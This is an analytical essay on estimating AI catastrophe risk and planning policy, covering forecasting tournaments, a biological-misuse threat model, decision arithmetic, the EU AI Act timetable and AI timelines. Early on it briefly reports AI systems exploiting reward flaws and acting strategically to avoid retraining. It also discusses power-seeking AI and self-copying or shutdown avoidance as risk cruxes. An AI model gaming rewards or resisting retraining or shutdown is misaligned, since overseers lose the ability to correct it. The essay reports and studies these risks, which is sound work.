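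This method lets two people who disagree about the total find the step they disagree on. For example, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median below 50%, so many AI researchers seem to doubt the third or fourth step of Carlsmith's argument. New evidence can also change the estimate for one step without affecting the others. Berger and Oehlsen report that AI systems have exploited flaws in how their developers reward them and have behaved strategically to avoid retraining, even in fairly simple settings. Someone who accepted that evidence would raise the 40% and could leave the 80% unchanged.

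However, the total is very sensitive to small disagreements about the individual figures. If a more sceptical reader lowers each of the first four by a quarter, the 5% falls to 1.6%. If a more worried reader raises each of them by a quarter, it rises to 12%.

The choice of steps also affects the estimate. A list of things that must all happen before a catastrophe tends to produce a low probability, since few people will assign 99% to any step. One can instead list the things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, and neither list is obviously the correct one. If the second list had five items, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all five went right would be 59%, leaving a 41% chance of disaster.

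Carlsmith's figure also covers only one route to catastrophe, so misuse and most structural risks add to it. He chose not to examine which interventions could lower the risk, so an official who accepted his number would still not know which ones to fund.

### The forecasting tournament

Carlsmith's estimate can't be fully checked before 2070, and he isn't paid for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address both problems in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. About half were specialists in these fields, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term political and economic events. Participants forecast individually, then debated in teams and revised their numbers. The institute gave prizes for good written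 explanations of the forecasts.

It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100. For dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict each other's forecasts and earn more for closer predictions. This gives people a reason to think carefully now, but it may also favour those who know how their colleagues think. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' better scores came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

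The median probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The table below compares these figures with the other main estimates, which use different definitions of disaster and different time frames.

| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | Median 5% |
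| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 (Hadshar) | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 because of AI | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 (Hadshar) | The same | Median 0.38% |
| "Concerned" group, 2023 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 20% |
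| "Sceptical" group, 2023 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | Median 0.12% |

The tournament also shows that the ranking of risks depends on how severity is defined. The superforecasters thought a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about twice as likely to come from nuclear weapons (4%) as from AI (2.13%). For extinction, they ranked AI (0.38%) above nuclear weapons (0.074%). Two governments could accept all these estimates and still choose different priorities if one cares mostly about the deaths of people now alive and the other cares mostly about the survival of the species.

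Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters put its risk much lower. When the institute asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first. They seem to have thought that AI was a smaller catastrophic risk than nuclear weapons but had received too little money so far. The answer about the extra $10,000 is more useful for choosing what to research next.

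The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results that help show which group to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system achieved gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that and three other tests of AI, the specialists had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

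On AI, the specialists made better guesses about mathematics tests, but across all subjects they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' track record is therefore a weaker reason to trust their low estimate of the risk than it seems, and the specialists' better guesses about mathematics tests don't show that their 3% is right.

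The experts were not a neutral sample. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months on a tournament about existential risk may be unusually open to strange ideas. Another commenter quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

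### Why the two sides did not converge

Few participants in the first study changed their minds, even though they had money at stake, months to argue and access to each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers this study, which brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

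Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Differing views on when powerful AI would arrive don't explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. They thought that killing every human would remain hard even for a very capable machine, and that society would respond to dangers as they appeared. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, whereas the sceptics' median date was 2450. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The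 worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

The institute also asked participants to look for *cruxes*, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The worried participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems safe, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from an AI that demonstrably sought power and did harm.

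Some readers blame the deadlock on the burden of proof. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a long argument, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that failing to persuade a group chosen for good judgement is a bad sign. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation for the original tournament, which is that people who expect no embarrassing feedback for decades may look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

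Research funders would do better to pay for tests whose results both sides have agreed in advance to care about than to pay the same sorts of people to debate the probability for longer. More of that debate is unlikely to produce agreement, and even the tests would probably have only a modest effect.

### From measured capabilities to a threat

A different kind of estimate combines tests of what AI systems can do with a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a given harm would come about. For biological misuse, somebody must want to cause an outbreak, obtain a dangerous pathogen, succeed at the laboratory work and release the pathogen, and the disease must then spread.

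The early studies had conflicting results. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers that a Politico article discussed in 2024. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, by the research organisation RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The same funder had supported both groups, and the two papers examined somewhat different conditions.

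Both findings could be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has to get past a knowledge barrier, a materials barrier and a laboratory barrier, with a 10% chance at each, so the overall chance of success is one in a thousand. If AI raises the chance of getting past the knowledge barrier from 10% to 30%, the overall chance triples. But if 90% of attackers could already find the knowledge they needed, even a perfect AI tutor would raise the overall chance by only about a ninth. The same test result can therefore mean a large rise in risk or hardly any, depending on which barrier was stopping people. Biosecurity professionals have long argued about whether buying DNA is the hard part.

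A reassuring result also goes out of date quickly. The RAND finding was about models from early 2024 or before. Berger and Oehlsen report that in February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said their models were approaching the thresholds they had set for helping to design biological weapons, and that AI systems had improved rapidly at virology. By June 2026 the heads of both companies had signed the open letter arguing that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers. They have seen more of the test results than almost anyone else. But they were asking Congress to put the burden on a different industry, so their signatures are weaker evidence than if they had made the same admission while supporting a rule on AI models.

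None of this amounts to a probability, because tests of a model cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many of them would fail in the laboratory anyway. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that estimate predates the newer results, and there is no formula for updating it. The institute asked the question in a separate survey instead of the main tournament because its funders feared that discussing such attacks in detail could spread dangerous information. Such secrecy may be wise, but it makes the reasoning harder for outsiders to check.

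The timing of the tests is a problem too. Berger and Oehlsen note that AI companies can't fully predict what a model will be able to do before they build it, and without good monitoring they may discover a dangerous ability only when millions of people are using the product.

Despite these gaps, a threat model can help researchers estimate how much a measure would reduce the harm, which surveys and tournaments leave out. If screening DNA orders stops half of all attackers at the materials barrier, and those attackers have no other source, it halves the overall risk. This is true whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million, so researchers can make progress on a measure's effect while they still disagree about the probability.

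### When a better estimate changes the decision

On the simplest account, a measure is worth adopting if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *r* the share of the harm that the measure removes and *C* the measure's cost, the measure is worth adopting when *p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*).

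If a measure costs 10 units and removes a tenth of a 10,000-unit harm, it is worth adopting when the probability of the harm exceeds 10 / (0.1 × 10,000), or 1%. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of roughly 0.4% should therefore reject the measure, and someone who accepts the specialists' 3% should adopt it. If the measure costs 1 unit, the threshold falls to 0.1% and both should adopt it; if it costs 50 units, the threshold rises to 5% and both should reject it. In this example, the disagreement between the two groups affects only measures that cost between 4 and 30 units.

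The same arithmetic gives the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision is expected to be if somebody answers a question first. Suppose an official thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right. Adopting the 10-unit measure immediately prevents 17 units of harm on average, for a net gain of 7. If a study could reveal the true probability first, the official would adopt the measure only in the 3% case, where the net gain is 20, and would do nothing in the other case. The average net gain would then be 10, which is 3 more than without the study, so the study is worth up to 3 units. The official would adopt the 1-unit measure whatever the study found, so further work on the size of the risk would not change that decision.

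Research on the other quantities can matter more than research on *p*. If the 10-unit measure removed a hundredth of the harm instead of a tenth, its threshold would rise to 10%, and the superforecasters and the specialists would agree to drop it. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and both groups would agree to adopt it. People who have argued for years about *p* may agree on what to do sooner if they study how well the measure works.

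Real decisions are more complicated than this calculation. A government with a limited budget has to compare a measure with the best alternative use of the money, which raises the threshold. The calculation also assumes that a measure never makes things worse. The people who bear the costs are often not the ones who benefit, so a measure that passes the test can still be unfair or politically impossible.

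### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Many people object to putting such numbers into a formula at all. In defending its survey, AI Impacts states the objection that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. Experts contradict themselves when the wording of a question changes, and forecasters with good records disagree with specialists by a factor of eight, or by more than a hundred in the follow-up study. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

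AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. Whether a government promotes a technology or regulates it, the decision rests on a guess about how much harm the technology will do. The guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who decides. Even a rough survey can also correct factual mistakes, such as the claim some commentators used to make that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

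This reply shows that officials can't avoid relying on some guess, but not that they should rely on a calculation. AI Impacts recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and responding with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. People can follow that advice and still use the formula if they use it to check whether a decision stays the same across all the estimates they find credible. The decision on the 1-unit measure does stay the same, so nobody has to settle whether the superforecasters or the specialists are right before making it.

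The objection is much stronger when the supposed harm is enormous. If losing the whole future of humanity counts as 100 million units, then a measure that costs 10 units and removes a tenth of the harm is worth adopting at any probability above one in a million, so almost any measure would pass. But a change of wording moved the college graduates' answers by a factor of nearly a million, and no method described here can reliably tell one in a million from one in a thousand. An advocate whose case depends on that difference has to defend the measure on other grounds.

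## How much policy work is needed, and by when

An official who knew the exact size of a risk would still have to plan the work of reducing it. The amount of policy work a problem needs is the work required beyond what governments, companies and academics would do anyway. If a standards body is already writing a security standard for AI laboratories, a think tank that writes a second one adds very little.

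Nobody can estimate how much policy work is needed without some idea of the deadline. Work that others will do anyway reduces that amount only if they finish it in time. If a standards body will finish a standard in 2032 but a law needs it in 2029, the body's work doesn't reduce what others have to do before 2029.

### An estimate in person-years

A policy measure goes through about six steps before it has any effect. People have to work out how the harm would come about, compare options, draft a text, consult those it would affect, get it adopted and set up enforcement. Each step requires work, measured in person-years, and a minimum amount of calendar time. Extra staff can shorten the calendar time only a little, because they can't, for example, make a parliament vote sooner.

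The figures in this table are invented, purely to illustrate the method. They describe one measure.

| Step | Total effort (person-years) | Others would do anyway, in time | Left to add | Shortest time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Options | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Drafting | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Consultation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Adoption | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Enforcement | 8 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
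| Total | 24 | 12 | 12 | 42 |

Suppose a problem needs four such measures, or 48 person-years of added work. Twelve researchers who can each give it half their time supply six person-years a year, so they need eight years. Twenty-four researchers need four years. Forty-eight could supply the person-years in two, but the steps take at least 42 months however many people work on them, so hiring more than about 28 researchers would not finish the work sooner.

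If the four measures all address the same danger, they can share one threat model. That saves nine person-years, or a year and a half for the team of twelve, which is a good reason to build threat models early.

The estimate also assumes that every draft becomes law. If only half do, each successful measure takes 21 person-years instead of 12, because the nine person-years of work up to and including adoption are needed twice on average (9 ÷ 0.5 + 3 = 21). The twelve researchers would then need 14 years, not counting the saving from a shared threat model.

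The column for other people's work is the hardest to fill in, because it describes what would happen if the researchers did nothing. If others would do 18 of the 24 person-years instead of 12, the remaining work falls from 12 person-years to 6. Researchers can look up what agencies have budgeted and what standards bodies have scheduled, but those plans slip, as they have in the European Union.

### Three weeks in 1991

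The best-known case of fast policy on a catastrophic risk concerns nuclear weapons. In August 1991 a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed and the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, began to break up. Senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow soon afterwards and became convinced that the United States had to help keep the arsenal under control. He and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defence money for this and for humanitarian aid. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan after the White House gave them little support and opponents called it a handout to the Soviet Union.

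That autumn Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard were finishing *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report on what could happen to the weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded it, and Carnegie's president arranged for Carter to brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. The two senators then had him brief their colleagues over breakfast on 21 November. Several senators who had opposed the earlier plan changed their votes, and Carter helped Nunn and Lugar's staff write a new bill. President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. By 2013, as Muehlhauser notes, the Nunn-Lugar programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

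Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, uses the failed plan as a rough control for the effect of the research, since it contained many of the same provisions and failed only weeks earlier. But the research wasn't the only thing that changed. Lugar's support made the effort bipartisan, and Soviet officials travelled to Washington to describe how bad things were. Nunn and Lugar were also considering similar legislation before they saw the research. Soskis concludes that a similar bill might have passed without the research, but almost certainly not as fast. In the terms of the table, others would have done much of Carter's work anyway, though perhaps too late.

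Three weeks also understates how long the whole job took. Carnegie had launched a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and both Carnegie and MacArthur had been funding research in the field for more than a decade. According to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, Nunn and Lugar already belonged to a Carnegie-funded group of experts that met regularly to discuss how to limit the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The senators already knew analysts who understood the problem, and the crisis shortened only the last steps before adoption.

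The law was also unusually easy to pass quickly. It gave money to a partner who was asking for help. No company had to change its products, so nobody had to write a technical standard or train inspectors before it could start. A law that funds a government team to test AI models might pass as quickly, but a law that tells developers what they may build probably wouldn't. Muehlhauser uses the case only to show that governing a technology can have a very large effect, and doesn't suggest that the risks of AI resemble those of loose warheads.

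### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is an example of the slower kind. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The later dates below come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes made in 2026.

- August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- February 2025: its bans on certain practices apply.
- August 2025: duties begin for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.
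- August 2026: most of the other rules apply, and authorities can start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.
- December 2026: new bans apply to AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material.
- December 2027: rules apply to high-risk uses such as hiring.
- August 2028: rules apply to high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate.

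In early December 2026, the Act is in force and most of it applies, but the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Companies were originally due to follow the first of these rules in August 2026. On the current schedule, the high-risk rules for hiring systems will apply six years and eight months after the Act was proposed, and those for AI inside regulated products will apply more than seven years after the proposal.

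The legislature accounts for about half of that. Much of the recent delay comes from work that had to be done after the law was adopted. The European Commission says that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, did not finish the technical standards by the requested date of August 2025. The standards are optional, but without them companies can't be sure what compliance involves, and authorities don't know what to check. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the dates, also attributes the delay to member states setting up their supervisory arrangements late.

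Postponing rules in the EU AI Act took eight months, even though the change was targeted and had a hard deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) traces the amendment from a Commission package of 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the postponed rules would have applied.

Delaying a law can let some systems avoid it even after it takes effect. Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act isn't retroactive. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate it, told Soares that a hiring system sold before 2 December 2027 may stay outside the rules indefinitely unless somebody substantially alters it. Companies therefore have a reason to sell their riskiest systems before that date.

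Extra time may not fix the underlying problem either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment mainly gave Brussels more time. Anyone who shares her view would want more work on the options (the second row of the table), while the Commission's account points to the last row.

### Is early work wasted?

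If policy takes this long, starting early seems right, but Open Philanthropy set out a case against it in 2015. On that view, the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and others would do the most important work once the risks were closer and better understood, whatever anyone did in 2015. Early efforts might therefore be redundant, or much less efficient than later ones.

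The argument for waiting is strongest when research depends on details of the technology. A rule written in 2015 for the AI systems people imagined then would have needed a complete rewrite for language models. Later researchers also have more evidence, more colleagues and usually more money.

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons to start early. Some risks might arrive sooner than expected, since in a survey at the time many researchers gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. A mature research field might have to exist years before the technology does, and building one takes time. Early work might also help with nearer problems such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment.

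Of these replies, the point about building a field has the best support, because it matches what happened in 1991. Carter's report was finished late, in the middle of the crisis, and would have been much harder to write without the people and contacts that a decade of earlier grants had paid for. The other replies are weaker. Helping with surveillance is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that early work reduces the risks from advanced AI. The possibility of a faster timeline justifies some insurance but doesn't show how much. The redundancy argument therefore seems right about many particular studies, but wrong about training the people who can do them.

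### Leaving questions to AI

In a newer version of the argument, the later researchers may be AI systems. *Which questions can't we punt?* (that is, leave for later) starts by observing that there are more open questions about AI strategy than people to answer them. At some point AI will greatly increase the capacity for such research. A study finished today will then have saved only a little cheap AI labour, unless someone used it before that point or it helped the increase come sooner or go better.

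The essay calls the time until then the early period, and suggests setting its end at a month or two after research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. Its guess is five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. At that capacity, the illustrative team of twelve would finish its eight years of work in about a month.

The test that follows puts the burden of proof on later-stage questions. Researchers should assume that a question about, say, superintelligent AI can wait, and take it up only if they have a definite reason to think it is timely. It isn't enough that the subject is important and few people work on it. Several kinds of reason count:

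- People will have to make a decision that depends on the answer during the early period.
- A choice made in that period will be hard to reverse.
- The answer requires a long chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before, so that extra researchers can't speed it up much.
- The work supplies basic concepts. AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it can invent better ones.

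The test can postpone part of a subject and keep the rest. Designing a legal system for people to share with superintelligent agents can wait, but rules for weaker systems can't. How to divide up distant galaxies can also wait. Researchers need to identify sooner which parts of a country's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work of government, because somebody has to repair them before that happens. On AI welfare, the essay would postpone the question of exactly how companies should respond when a model reports on its own state, but keep the question of which early decisions might be hard to undo. It also recommends a brief first look at postponed questions, in case some of them can't wait after all.

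This is a better test than asking which questions matter most, because it connects each one to a decision and a date. But the table shows a gap in it. Faster research shortens the first three steps but does much less to shorten consultation, adoption and enforcement, which take 29 of the 42 months in the example. A question can therefore be left to AI only if the answer will arrive early enough for people to act on it. If a measure has to be working in seven years, the research must be finished within 55 months to leave 29 for the later steps. Researchers who wait for the hundredfold increase will miss that date if the increase comes in 60 months, which is the essay's guess, but could safely wait if it comes in 18.

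The argument also depends on the order in which abilities appear. The essay assumes that small changes will mostly come before large ones, but concedes that a very sudden jump could bring superintelligence before the early period is over. It also notes that AI could produce huge quantities of plausible but poor research, and lists how to get real help from early systems among the questions that can't wait. It doesn't consider that the companies regulators most want to understand will probably have the best research systems first, so a government that has postponed its own thinking may have to borrow a company's AI to decide how to regulate that company.

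### Forecasts that differ by decades

How long the early period lasts depends on when very capable AI arrives, and informed people disagree about this by more than twenty years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the slower view, from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel gave forecasts for a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters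 said 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. In its November 2026 update, quoted by Mowshowitz, all the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

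Different definitions explain some of the gap. A system that automates AI research could arrive well before one that beats professionals in every office job, and the panel's question also sets a cost limit and requires majority agreement. But automating all white-collar work is close to what the panel was asked about, and on that the two groups disagree. The panel's figures imply a lower probability for 2039 than the AI Futures Project gives for the end of 2027.

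The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and its members might answer differently now. They had already underestimated progress on a narrower question. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. This is good evidence that the experts underestimate progress in software, but weaker evidence that they underestimate it in the other occupations the definition covers, such as nursing managers and lawyers.

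The AI Futures Project's forecasts have a different weakness in that their dates move a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. By November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest reason was METR's report, which covers only one company. Changing one's mind on new evidence is sensible, but someone who plans a three-year project around a date that can move three years in a few months will often have to start again.

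The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says there is nothing close to an expert consensus on timelines. The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition, while a combination of two prediction sites gave even odds by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His advice doesn't depend on which estimate is right. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

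### Ten years or one

Policymakers need to propose a measure years before very capable AI arrives, because it has to be working by then. If a new law took as long as the AI Act needs to apply to hiring systems, policymakers would have to propose it by 2043 for it to be ready for 2050, and would have had to propose it in the spring of 2021 for it to be ready for the end of 2027.

With ten years left, a law that took that long would still fit, leaving a little over three years beforehand for threat models, options and drafting. The twelve researchers in the example could supply 60 person-years, enough for all four measures and some revision. With one year left, they could supply six person-years, half of what a single measure needs. Even the shortest route through all the steps would take three and a half years.

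| Kind of work | If ten years remain | If one year remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers, founding institutes | Near the top, since everything later depends on it | Stop, except for people who can start at once |
| Threat models | Build them carefully and share them between measures | Use what exists, and fill only gaps that would change a draft |
| New laws on AI developers | Begin now, and plan for late standards | Only bills already written, or narrow amendments |
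| Existing legal powers | A way to learn what a permanent law should say | Top of the list |
| Voluntary company commitments | Test them, then write the useful ones into law | Negotiate them now, and accept crude ones |
| Laws for living with superintelligent agents | Leave for later, after a cheap first look | Leave, because no answer would reach a legislature in time |

Existing powers, such as a congressional subpoena for METR's full report, become a much higher priority when time is short because using them skips most of the steps that new policy requires. A rough two-page memo for an official who can use such a power next month is then more useful than a careful book, though the book may be more useful if there are ten years left.

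The AI Futures Project has acted roughly as the right-hand column suggests. It published tentative proposals for American regulation in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Both came before the project sharply shortened its forecasts in November.

Nobody knows which column applies, so researchers have to divide their time. A team that prepares for ten years and has only one may have nothing finished when officials ask for it, which is worse than losing about a year of slower work by preparing for one year and having ten. That favours doing the short list first. But the argument will be just as persuasive the following year, and a field that always expects to have only one year left will never train anybody. Reserving a fixed share of time for slower work, regardless of new forecasts, would guard against this, although no one has a good way to calculate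 the share.

Some tasks are high priority whether there is one year left or ten. One is to decide which internal figures would reveal a speed-up at an AI developer. With one year left, officials could ask companies to share those figures voluntarily or demand them under existing powers. With ten, legislators could make the same list the core of a reporting law, and they would have several years of actual figures to study before writing it.

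## Finding out which policy goals help and which harm

A policy measure can be ready on time, work as intended and still leave the world worse off. In 2020 Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, said the funder often passed over intermediate goals partly because its staff didn't know whether the goals were achievable, or whether achieving them would be good or bad for society in the long run.

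He uses *sign uncertainty* to mean not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, as distinct from not knowing how much good it would do. He encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as grants for technical safety research.

He gave two examples. Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, or it might leave less time to work out how to manage the technology.

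### How tighter regulation could help or harm

Suppose the United States and Europe required developers to test every new model for dangerous abilities and fix any problems before release. A company might then discover that its model could guide someone through making a pathogen, and correct this before the public had access. Its competitors would face the same rule, so none could gain by skipping the tests, and the delay would give safety researchers more time. Other countries might also copy the rule. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) guessed that global regulation would spread much as the October 2022 chip export controls had, with the United States moving first and then persuading other influential countries to join.

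The same rule could also do harm. The tests take months, and developers elsewhere can use those months to catch up. If they pull ahead, the most capable systems will come from a country that tests and cooperates less. If they only get close, the regulated companies may rush whatever the rule doesn't cover.

Whether the rule helps depends partly on facts that researchers can study. A rule that delays the regulated countries by three months leaves them nine months ahead if their lead was twelve months, but a month behind if it was two. It also depends on what one fears. Someone who expects any developer to lose control of a sufficiently capable system won't care much who builds it first and will welcome delay almost anywhere, while someone who mainly fears what an authoritarian government would do with such a system will care a lot about the lead. This disagreement has persisted. Winter and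 Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would lower the long-term chance of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

In early 2022, Muehlhauser weakly favoured what he calls "US boosting", such as subsidies for chip factories or AI research. A year later, he weakly expected these policies to do more harm than good, partly because they probably bring very capable AI closer. He changed his mind even though he was well informed and worked on the question full-time, and he added that more analysis could change it again.

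### What it costs not to know the sign

Muehlhauser illustrated why this matters to a funder with a hypothetical $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. A funder that could buy the same benefit elsewhere for $40,000 a unit should make the grant in the first case but not in the second, even though the grant is twice as likely to produce 100 units of benefit as 100 units of harm.

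The table extends his example to higher chances of harm. In every row the chance of 100 units of benefit is 40%.

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected value if the funder decides now | Expected value if the funder learns the effect first | Most that learning it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 30% | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 (the funder refuses, since the grant is worth −10) | 40 | 40 |

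With a 30% chance of harm, the grant is worth 10 units. If a study could reveal the effect beforehand, the funder would make the grant only when it would do good, which restores the value to 40. The study is therefore worth up to 30 units, three times as much as the grant. This ignores the money saved by not paying for grants that would do nothing. If ten similar grants serve the same goal, one study could inform all of them.

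Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a study detects two thirds of the harmful grants but also misclassifies a quarter of the good ones as harmful. The funder then keeps a 30% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 10% chance of 100 units of harm, which is worth 20 units. The study therefore adds 10 units instead of 30. That still equals the grant's value without the study, but a slightly worse study would add little.

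### Why the sign was hard to learn

If research on signs is so valuable, a funder with plenty of money should simply buy more of it. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser explained why this didn't work. ("Longtermists" are people who give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future.) He listed three bottlenecks:

- Very few people are sympathetic to longtermism, and even fewer of them have the skills and experience to work on AI governance.
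- The field lacks *strategic clarity*, which means knowing well enough which intermediate goals are worth pursuing to act on them.
- It is hard to define research projects that would provide this clarity if people who don't share the longtermist perspective carried them out.

Each of these problems makes the others worse. With a clear list of good goals, the funder could have paid anyone who was pursuing them effectively, whatever their philosophy. But it needed researchers who understood the list's purpose to draw it up, and there were hardly any. It couldn't easily hire outsiders, because people who study the same question for a different purpose tend to approach it differently. Disentanglement research was supposed to break this cycle.

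Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other experienced people and found very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of existential catastrophe, and about how one would most likely happen. He suspected there was even less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because the field had more veterans and so more views. Agreement had been easier to reach in work on pandemics, which the same funder also supported.

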